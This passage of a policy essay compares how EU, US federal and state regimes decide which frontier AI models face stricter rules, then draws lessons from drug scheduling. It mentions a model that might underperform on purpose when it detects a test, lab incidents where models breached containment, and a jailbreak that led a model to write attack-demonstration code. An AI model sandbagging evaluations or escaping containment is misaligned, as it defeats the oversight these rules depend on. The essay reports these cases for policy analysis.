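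0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) ≈ 0.13

That is more than twice the gap between the two models. A stable ranking supports the method as a whole, but it gives little assurance to a provider whose model is close to the threshold.

In the same example, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was ranked far too low, at 31st of 33, because it kept reaching its output limit before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues flag the result as a fault in the testing. A regulator would need someone to notice such faults, particularly when the provider benefits from them.

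A provider could also deliberately lower its score by training the model to fail the tests or by running them badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and use the authority's own result if the authority got much better performance with the same method. They also expect concern for reputation to discourage low scores, since customers may take one as a sign of a poor model. These measures are aimed at providers and would not catch a model that underperforms on its own when it detects a test.

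Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the instructions every six months. They already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was too easy to separate the best models. They ran their example in February of that year, and wrote that by July o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. A rising reference would let older models leave the tier without becoming less capable. This follows from the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities, but it is an odd result for a law about danger, because a model that could help someone build a weapon last year can still do so when better models exist.

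Some researchers object to using principal components at all. Modern models do brilliantly on some tasks and poorly on others that look similar. The *ADELE technical blog* calls it inconsistent to accept this while holding that models have only one to three underlying capabilities. It also doubts that scores based on these components predict performance on new tests or in real use. The objection is strongest for specific dangers, because a single score for general ability could hide unusual strength in biology, and none of the four tests in the example was designed to measure a dangerous skill.

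A companion study by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, tries to fill this gap by adding safety benchmarks for particular risks, such as cyberattack and loss of control. Only models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields would need the more expensive tests. The study acknowledges that safety benchmarks are still being developed. Even so, this is the better design, because the general score would only have to select models for closer examination, not measure their danger.

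### Counting users

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, address a different kind of harm. A chatbot with a slight political or cultural bias does little to any one user, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people rely on it. Neither a compute threshold nor a benchmark score would reliably identify such a model.

Under this proposal, reach is the number of people who interact directly with a particular model. Each month, the companies that offer the model would report how many people in the EU had sent it more than a set number of requests, counting registered accounts where possible and IP addresses otherwise. The authority would add up the reports for each model and compare the total with a threshold. Companies with few users would not have to report.

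Röttger and colleagues don't set exact thresholds, because nobody yet knows how many people use each model. They expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of companies to report, and suggest that reach might become relevant to systemic risk once it is in the millions. They propose collecting reports for several months before fixing either threshold.

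The count would be rough, since one business customer may build a model into an app with a million users yet appear as a single user in the developer's records. Röttger and colleagues propose that the app's operator report its own users, which would fix the undercount if the operator complies. This method would also count some people twice, though they think the effect is negligible. They reject easier sources of data because downloads and news coverage measure popularity rather than use, and people who answer surveys often do not know which model they are using.

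The scheme has two larger problems. Röttger and colleagues do not address whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand monthly reports, and without them the scheme has no data. The obligations also don't fit the harm well. Protecting a model against theft does nothing about bias, and the draft Code of Practice they examined focused mainly on dangerous capabilities. They rightly argue that the general duties to assess and reduce risk could still cover bias, but a provider could reasonably ask why a popular and unremarkable chatbot should need the same security as a model that can attack well-protected networks. It would make more sense to write separate duties for widely used models than to put them in a tier designed for the most capable ones.

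### What has happened since August 2026

The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Providers' duty to notify the Commission had already applied for a year. The Commission explained that the AI Office had received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, and that these dialogues would remain its first choice. It added that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code of Practice.

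The Commission did not say how many notifications it had received, and it mentioned no rebuttals or designations. There may still have been some, since providers make their arguments to the Commission in private. It is also unclear whether the Commission has published the list that Article 52 requires. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that in September the Commission declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU. A current list would help answer that question and show customers and researchers which models had to meet the stricter rules.

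The visible enforcement concerns the conduct of companies whose leading models almost everyone would place in the tier. After OpenAI's agents were involved in security incidents, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the company had changed as a result. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The answer also matters for classification, because the duty to notify can begin before training does, but it achieves less if the safety obligations apply only once a model is released.

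The inquiry does not test what providers declare about themselves, which is the part of the system that depends most on trust. In November, three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on these declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They are right about compute in particular, because a provider that wrongly puts its model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, sends no notification and so gives the Commission nothing to examine. The Commission could still designate that model, but only if it had some other reason to look at it.

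## How does the United States decide which models are covered?

The US government chose to test models itself, rather than depend on providers for their training compute figures as the European Commission does, but it tests only for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the testing mainly to security agencies, keeps the tests secret and asks developers to take part voluntarily. Ten days later the government used other powers to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and that month the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a third model. California and New York have passed laws with public thresholds that developers apply to themselves.

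### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. A model whose cyber capabilities exceed the threshold is a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it also exceeded that threshold.

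The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", the organisations that get a model early, and can work with the government to choose them. The public may wait longer than 30 days, since these partners get access first. Part of the purpose is to let defenders use the same capabilities as attackers. Section 2 directs CISA to help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

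The order is unclear about what the NSA director decides. It tells the agencies to "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered, and adds that the director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold, because that is all the agencies have been told to determine. But someone also has to designate models, and a later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government", not the director, whether a model qualifies. The director may set the threshold, rule on each model, or do both. If the director only sets a threshold score, a developer that knows the score and the test could work out for itself whether its model is covered, but if the director rules on each model, the score may be only one consideration.

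Section 3 ends with a clause that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to government departments. The order therefore left officials free to use those powers to restrict a model.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been completed on time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials discussed the final version with staff from several companies, but the White House did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. An official quoted in The Next Web's *The White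 House says its AI framework is done* (2026) implied that the framework was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that cyber benchmarks would show which models were state of the art, but that developers and the White House might still interpret the phrase differently. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and thought that Meta and SpaceX might escape it. The EU's definition of "high impact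 capabilities" is similarly vague, but the EU also gives providers a compute threshold.

During the review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Several officials would take part, not just one agency. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and would limit employees' access to them during the review. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that many earlier proposals overlooked companies' own use of unreleased models. Submitting a model just before release does little to address such use, because staff may already have used the model for months.

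The framework also exempts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report this in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, citing three people familiar with the policy. Axios added that the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. There is a practical case for the exemption, since open models were less capable than the best closed ones and a voluntary American scheme has little influence over Chinese developers. But developers cannot withdraw a dangerous open model once people have downloaded it, as they could a closed one. A review before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one, and the exemption makes sense only while open models remain well behind.

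The commercial effects are harder to predict. Nolan notes that the exemption spares companies trying to catch up, but some open-source developers fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The companies that commented on the draft can plan around the rules, but a smaller rival may not know whether it needs to.

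The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October, it withheld all 30 further records it had found, despite an agreement between the two sides in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

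The government did have to list what it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the list includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly on national security grounds, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government cited a draft executive order from May as the framework's legal authority, and withheld that too.

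### The order to Anthropic

The government acted against two models before officials had finished writing the framework. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

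The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the order was most likely based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

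The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the researchers had found a gap in Fable's safeguards but no unusual ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also said that the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong, but the public has only the company's account of both its tests and the centre's view.

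The action therefore concerned a jailbreak, which is a failure of safeguards, whereas Executive Order 14409 classifies models by capability. The European Commission disregards safeguards when it decides whether a model belongs in the upper tier. Governments have good reason to act when safeguards fail, because the public is then exposed to abilities that the developer meant to block, but they need to decide how serious a failure must be before they act. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow ones "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

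On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to both models resumed the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

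The United States attached conditions when it lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) adds that these protocols concern the release of models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic therefore took on obligations for models it had not yet built, without any public decision about which tier those models belonged in.

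### GPT-5.6 and the choice of partners

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked, but not ordered, OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. The preview opened the next day to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

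Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent officials a list. Axios reported that the government had approved the participants, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* described case-by-case approval with no clear eligibility criteria. In July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed a CNBC report that the partner lists for both companies' cybersecurity programmes now needed government approval. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

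The withheld records support the reports of government approval. Bot Mutiny found that 28 of the 30 records are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model, and that the government took the partners' names from customer lists the companies had submitted. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing individual customers more than a month before they finished the framework. Deciding who gets early access is a considerable power in itself, because a strong model can help one company fix its weaknesses or improve its products before a competitor can.

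OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to making it the default, saying it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, less than two weeks after the preview began.

### Is the system voluntary?

The administration presents its actions as cooperation with industry and, in Anthropic's case, as a response to a security threat. Officials feared that hostile users would bypass safeguards and that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would misuse the models. According to TechSpot, the staggered release of GPT-5.6 was meant to let US intelligence agencies find threats before malicious users and foreign governments could get the model. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own limits as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

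Critics call the result a licensing system, as Conner does in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he argues that the export controls served as an implicit threat to every other developer, and that officials could use a secret process to reward allies or punish opponents. He notes that the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. It had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This does not prove that the June order was retaliation, but outsiders cannot rule that out because the government has not published its reasons.

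Nolan quotes two critics who would normally disagree about regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours free markets, expects the administration's approach to be more "arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, objects that rules known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency in charge.

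The critics are largely right about Anthropic. It faces renewed export restrictions if it does not cooperate on future releases, so it cannot freely refuse. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the order, the government had already shown what it might do after a refusal. The evidence about other developers is weaker. OpenAI complied, so its case does not show what would have happened if it had refused, though Ramkumar reports that industry executives consider bypassing the review risky.

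Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block a dangerous release, but it wants Congress to write that power into law, with a transparent process based on technical evidence. That would answer the main criticism without leaving the decision to developers.

### The states' public thresholds

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers can check for themselves whether they exceed its two thresholds, 10^26 FLOP of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue.

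New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two figures. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for large developers at $100 million in spending on computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and the amended law uses revenue instead. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

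The federal government may try to override these laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under a White House framework for federal legislation, which the privacy group EPIC has criticised, Congress would also pre-empt state laws that conflict with a national strategy of "global AI dominance". Neither step repeals a state law, which would take an act of Congress, but a court could block a law it found unconstitutional or in conflict with federal law. Executive Order 14409 has no provision that overrides state law.

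The state and federal approaches can classify the same model differently. A closed model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP falls below both states' thresholds, but the federal government could treat it as covered if it is exceptionally good at hacking. An open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model under state law, yet is reportedly exempt from the federal framework however well it can hack. The approaches also differ in how they treat developers:

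| | Federal framework | Export-control order | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A developer can ask about a model in development | Anthropic had to comply immediately | Developers can estimate compute before training |
| Secrecy | Tests are classified and the framework is unpublished | The government did not publish the order or its reasons | Thresholds and duties are public |
| Discretion | Officials interpret undefined terms | Officials decide when a risk justifies action | Little over which models are covered |
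| Appeal | The order creates no right of appeal | Very limited judicial review | The state must go to court to impose a penalty |

Some of the federal secrecy is justified. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to pass or fail them, and attackers would learn which skills American agencies consider most dangerous. Neither risk justifies hiding the definition of a covered model or the duties of participating companies, which the government could publish without revealing the questions.

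Federal officials also need some discretion, because hacking ability can improve suddenly and compute is a poor measure of it. Two developers with the same training budget may produce models with very different hacking abilities. The state laws would treat both models alike, and a legislature could take months to respond if less expensive models became dangerous. If developers submit their models, a classified test can detect the difference, and officials can update the test quickly.

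The lack of an appeal is harder to defend. The 2018 export-control law exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual rules for judicial review of federal agencies, so a company challenging an order has to rely mainly on constitutional claims. In California and New York, the attorney general has to bring a civil case to collect a penalty, and the developer can argue in open court that the law does not apply to it. The federal government could offer something similar without delaying urgent action by restricting a model first and then giving the developer a prompt hearing before a judge who can see the classified evidence.

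## How are controlled drugs classified, and how well does it work?

Under the US Controlled Substances Act of 1970, federal officials place each controlled drug in one of five schedules, which determine who may handle it and how severely courts can punish violations. A drug company can supply evidence and propose a schedule, but it cannot choose one. In Britain, the government also makes the decision. Both countries take scientific advice, and both have handled obscure drugs much more smoothly than those that divide voters.

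### Five schedules and eight factors

The U.S. Code's *Schedules of controlled substances* requires officials to make specific findings before placing a drug in a schedule, with narrow exceptions for treaty obligations and for chemicals used to make controlled drugs.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Safety or dependence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety, even under medical supervision | Heroin, LSD |
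| II | High | Yes, sometimes with severe restrictions | Abuse may cause severe dependence | Fentanyl, cocaine |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine, anabolic steroids |
| IV | Lower than III | Yes | Less dependence than III | Diazepam (Valium) |
| V | Lower than IV | Yes | Less dependence than IV | Some cough medicines with codeine |

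A drug's schedule depends on its medical use as well as how dangerous it is. Fentanyl kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, but it is in Schedule II because doctors use it as a painkiller. LSD rarely kills anyone, but it is in the stricter Schedule I.

Officials must also consider eight factors: the drug's potential for abuse, its pharmacological effects, the state of scientific knowledge about it, its history and current pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious that abuse is, the risk to public health, the likelihood of dependence, and whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled drug. Like the EU's criteria for designating AI models, these factors have no assigned weights.

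### Who decides

The U.S. Code's *Authority and criteria for classification of substances* gives the power to schedule drugs to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA can open a case itself or at the request of the Department of Health and Human Services. Any interested party, such as a manufacturer, patient group or campaigner, can also petition for a change.

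Before DEA proposes a rule, it must ask the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leads the evaluation and, according to the Federal Register, needs the agreement of the National Institute on Drug Abuse. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Authority and Criteria for Classification of Substances*, the department's findings bind DEA on scientific and medical matters, and DEA cannot control a drug that the department recommends leaving uncontrolled. A 2024 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel held that the health department's recommendation is binding only until DEA begins formal rulemaking, after which DEA owes it "significant deference".

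DEA then publishes a proposed rule, and people the rule would harm can request a hearing. An administrative law judge hears witnesses and recommends a decision, but DEA's administrator makes the final one. The losing side can go to a federal appeals court, which must accept DEA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported on how well this works. According to *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), which summarizes the report, the GAO examined 208 substances on which DEA had acted between 2020 and 2025. The law required a scientific evaluation by the health department for 95 of them, and DEA obtained one every time. DEA had published final decisions on 84 of those 95, and all 84 matched the department's recommendation.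 The other 113 substances, more than half the total, went through routes that don't require this evaluation.

The GAO also found that neither agency had written procedures for this work. FDA has never defined "potential for abuse", although every schedule depends on it, and its staff learn from one another how to evaluate drugs. FDA officials admitted that the lack of a definition makes it hard to evaluate substances that don't resemble anything already scheduled. FDA took three years to send DEA a recommendation on one such substance, xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers mix into street drugs. AI evaluators would face this problem regularly, because new models often have abilities that no earlier model had.

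The 84 matching decisions show that the agencies cooperate, but not that they classify drugs correctly or that the health department is really in charge. Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, argues that law-enforcement officials have taken over powers that Congress reserved for health experts. The matching decisions are consistent with this argument, because the agencies would also agree if the health department were applying DEA's standards. It did so on medical use, where FDA followed a five-part test that DEA had adopted in 1992. The health department introduced its own test only in 2023.

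### Acting before the evidence is complete

DEA can temporarily place a drug in Schedule I when necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. It considers only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. It has to notify the health department and consider any comments, but it does not have to wait for an evaluation. A temporary order lasts two years and can be extended for a third. Nobody can challenge the order directly in court, although a defendant in a criminal trial can dispute its validity. In July 2023 DEA used this power on five sedatives related to Valium, including etizolam.

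Such an order suits a single new drug, but in February 2018 DEA used one to temporarily place a whole chemical family, all "fentanyl-related substances," in Schedule I, because chemists were altering fentanyl slightly to stay outside the law. Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026) reports that permanent scheduling required an evaluation of each chemical in the family, and FDA officials estimated that there could be close to 24 million. DEA waited more than a year to ask the health department to start, and the first evaluations arrived in July 2020, after the original two years had run out. Congress kept extending the order until July 2025, when a new law put the whole family in Schedule I permanently.

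Classifying the family as a whole was reasonable, since nobody could have evaluated 24 million chemicals one at a time. But some of them may be harmless, and research organisations told the GAO in 2021 that courts might convict people over substances with little or no potential for abuse. The new law carries a minimum sentence of ten years for trafficking 100 grams or more of a fentanyl analogue, so someone could be sentenced to a decade in prison over a harmless substance.

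Congress had addressed altered drugs differently in 1986. Under its analogue rule, a substance counts as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it and it meets two conditions. Its chemical structure must be substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II, and it must have a similar or stronger effect, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. A jury decides at trial whether the substance qualifies, often after hearing chemists disagree about what "substantially similar" means, so no official has to classify it in advance. The state can therefore act against a drug it has never seen before, but sellers may not know in advance whether they are breaking the law. The Supreme Court reduced this unfairness in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) by requiring prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made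 it an analogue.

### Fifty-four years of marijuana

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970, partly as a stopgap while a national commission studied it. In May 1972 the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) petitioned to move the drug to Schedule V or remove it from the schedules. DEA's predecessor refused to accept the petition, arguing that a treaty obliged the United States to control marijuana. A federal appeals court sent the case back to the government in 1974, 1977 and 1980, and DEA did not hold full hearings until 1986.

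In September 1988 the administrative law judge, Francis Young, recommended moving marijuana to Schedule II because he found that enough doctors accepted it as a treatment for some patients, such as those with nausea from chemotherapy. DEA's administrator, John Lawn, rejected the recommendation in December 1989 and applied a much stricter test of medical acceptance. In 1991 the appeals court objected that a Schedule I drug might be unable to meet parts of that test, for instance because doctors cannot widely use a drug that the law forbids them to prescribe. DEA dropped those parts, rejected the petition again in 1992 under the remaining five-part test, and won in court in 1994.

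The five-part test asked for known and reproducible chemistry, adequate safety studies, well-controlled studies of whether the drug works, acceptance by qualified experts and widely available evidence. In practice, a drug needed something close to FDA approval to pass. DEA also rejected later petitions, taking nearly six years for one from 1995, nearly nine for one from 2002 and nearly five for one from 2011.

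President Biden restarted the process in October 2022 by asking for a review of marijuana's classification. The health department recommended Schedule III in August 2023, based on a new two-part test. A drug passed if licensed practitioners in state-authorised programmes widely used it medically and credible scientific evidence supported at least one of those uses. The Office of Legal Counsel decided in April 2024 that DEA's five-part test was too narrow and that passing the new one was enough. The Justice Department published a proposed rule the next month.

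The hearing was due to begin in January 2025, but the judge halted it while supporters of rescheduling appealed to DEA's administrator. They suspected DEA of opposing the rule it was supposed to defend. Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026) recounts how the case stalled for most of the year. In December, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish the process.

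In April 2026 the Justice Department moved some marijuana to Schedule III with immediate effect. The order covered FDA-approved products containing marijuana and marijuana under a state medical licence, according to Gibson Dunn's *DEA Downschedules State Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* (2026). The department used a power meant for carrying out treaties, which let it skip public comment, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Controlled Substances Act Scheduling Changes*. The order loosened control without a hearing, although in 1972 the government had cited a treaty as a reason not to consider loosening it. Opponents challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, where Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026) reported several cases in progress that June.

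A new hearing on all other marijuana opened on 29 June. Law360's *DEA Picks Only Pot Foes To Join Rescheduling Hearings* reported that DEA admitted only outside parties it understood to oppose the change. DEA had a legal reason, since its regulations reserve hearings for people whom a rule would harm, but this left an agency long hostile to rescheduling as the only party arguing for it. One of DEA's own pharmacologists testified that marijuana failed every scientific test the agency uses to establish medical use, according to *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026) in The Drug Report, an outlet that opposes rescheduling. DEA's closing brief still asked the judge to recommend Schedule III. Hasse's *Marijuana Rescheduling* (2026) noted that this brief mentioned the pharmacologist once, while the opponents' brief cited the same witness 25 times.

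The GAO's report then caused a further delay. FDA officials had told the auditors that the two-part test supplemented other methods rather than replacing them, and opponents cited this in asking to reopen the hearing. In October the judge, Derek Julius, refused but allowed more written argument, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that the parties had filed their last briefs by 6 November. They were waiting for the judge's recommendation, which DEA's administrator will be free to reject, as Lawn did in 1989.

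| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First petition to judge's recommendation | May 1972 to September 1988 | 16 years |
| Recommendation to DEA's rejection | September 1988 to December 1989 | 1 year 4 months |
| Rejection to final court ruling | December 1989 to February 1994 | 4 years 2 months |
| President's request to health recommendation | October 2022 to August 2023 | 11 months |
| Health recommendation to proposed rule | August 2023 to May 2024 | 9 months |
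| Proposed rule to start of hearing | May 2024 to June 2026 | 2 years 1 month |
| Start of hearing to last briefs | June to November 2026 | 4 months |

The scientific review in 2022 and 2023 was one of the quicker steps. Most of the delay came from arguments about procedure and about what "accepted medical use" means. Whether approval by state-licensed doctors should count is a legal and political question, on which marijuana's chemistry had no bearing. Because Schedule I status under the Act depends on accepted medical use, the dispute over who may define it has kept marijuana in the same category as heroin.

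### Britain and the dismissal of David Nutt

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts drugs into classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for A. The home secretary must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of outside experts, before asking Parliament to change a drug's class, but does not have to follow its advice. In 2008 the council recommended keeping cannabis in class C, but the government moved it to B. In February 2009 the council recommended moving ecstasy from A to B, but the government refused.

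David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist who chaired the council, criticised these decisions in a lecture that a research centre published that October. He argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him within days, saying that a government adviser could not also campaign against government policy. Five other members of the council resigned over the next two weeks.

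Johnson had a point, because Nutt had gone beyond describing the evidence and attacked ministers' choices. Ministers are also entitled to weigh things that scientists do not measure, such as what the public might infer from a lower class. But the statement about relative harm was the kind of judgement the council existed to provide. If advisers can lose their posts for making such judgements in public, voters will find it harder to tell when a minister has overruled scientific advice.

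Nutt set up an independent committee, and in November 2010 Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published its ranking of 20 drugs in the *Lancet*. At a one-day workshop, the experts scored each drug on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users (such as death and dependence) and seven for harm to others (such as crime and family breakdown). On each criterion the most harmful drug got 100, and a drug half as harmful got 50. The group then gave each criterion a weight, according to how much the gap between no harm and the worst harm mattered, and added up the results:

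overall harm = (weight 1 × score 1) + … + (weight 16 × score 16)

Harm to users made up 46 per cent of the total weight and harm to others 54 per cent. Alcohol scored highest at 72, with 26 points for harm to users and 46 for harm to others. Heroin scored 55 and crack cocaine 54. Tobacco scored 26 and cannabis 20, while ecstasy, LSD and magic mushrooms, all in class A, scored only 9, 7 and 6. There was practically no correlation between the scores and the legal classes (0.04).

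The result depends on the weights, but not delicately. If *u* is the share of the weight given to harm to users, the totals for alcohol and crack (as fractions of the maximum) are:

alcohol: (26/46) × *u* + (46/54) × (1 − *u*)

crack: (37/46) × *u* + (17/54) × (1 − *u*)

These are equal when *u* is about 0.69, so the group would have had to raise the users' share from 46 to about 69 per cent before crack overtook alcohol. In 2015 a panel of 40 European experts produced almost the same ranking, although Nutt and Phillips were also involved in that study.

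Critics objected to the ranking's basic approach as well as its weights. Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson argued in the journal *Addiction* in 2011 that no single ranking of harm could tell a government how to schedule drugs. Stephen Rolles and Fiona Measham objected that the ranking mixed harms from a drug with harms from its legal status. Heroin users, for example, suffer partly because they don't know the strength of illegally supplied heroin. Alcohol scores high partly because it is legal and widely drunk, so its score doesn't show what would happen if heroin were as easy to buy.

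The critics are right that the scores cannot determine a drug's legal class by themselves. But the study set out its criteria and weights where others could dispute them, which the British government had not done. AI regulators would face the same objection if they scored a widely used chatbot and a model skilled at hacking on a single scale of harm.

### What AI regulators could borrow

The most useful feature of the American system is that it separates scientific findings from the final decision. For AI, an expert body could determine what a model can do, and its finding could bind the authority that decides which obligations follow. The EU's scientific panel cannot bind the Commission, which can disregard its alerts. Britain's experience suggests that the experts would also need protection against dismissal for unwelcome findings.

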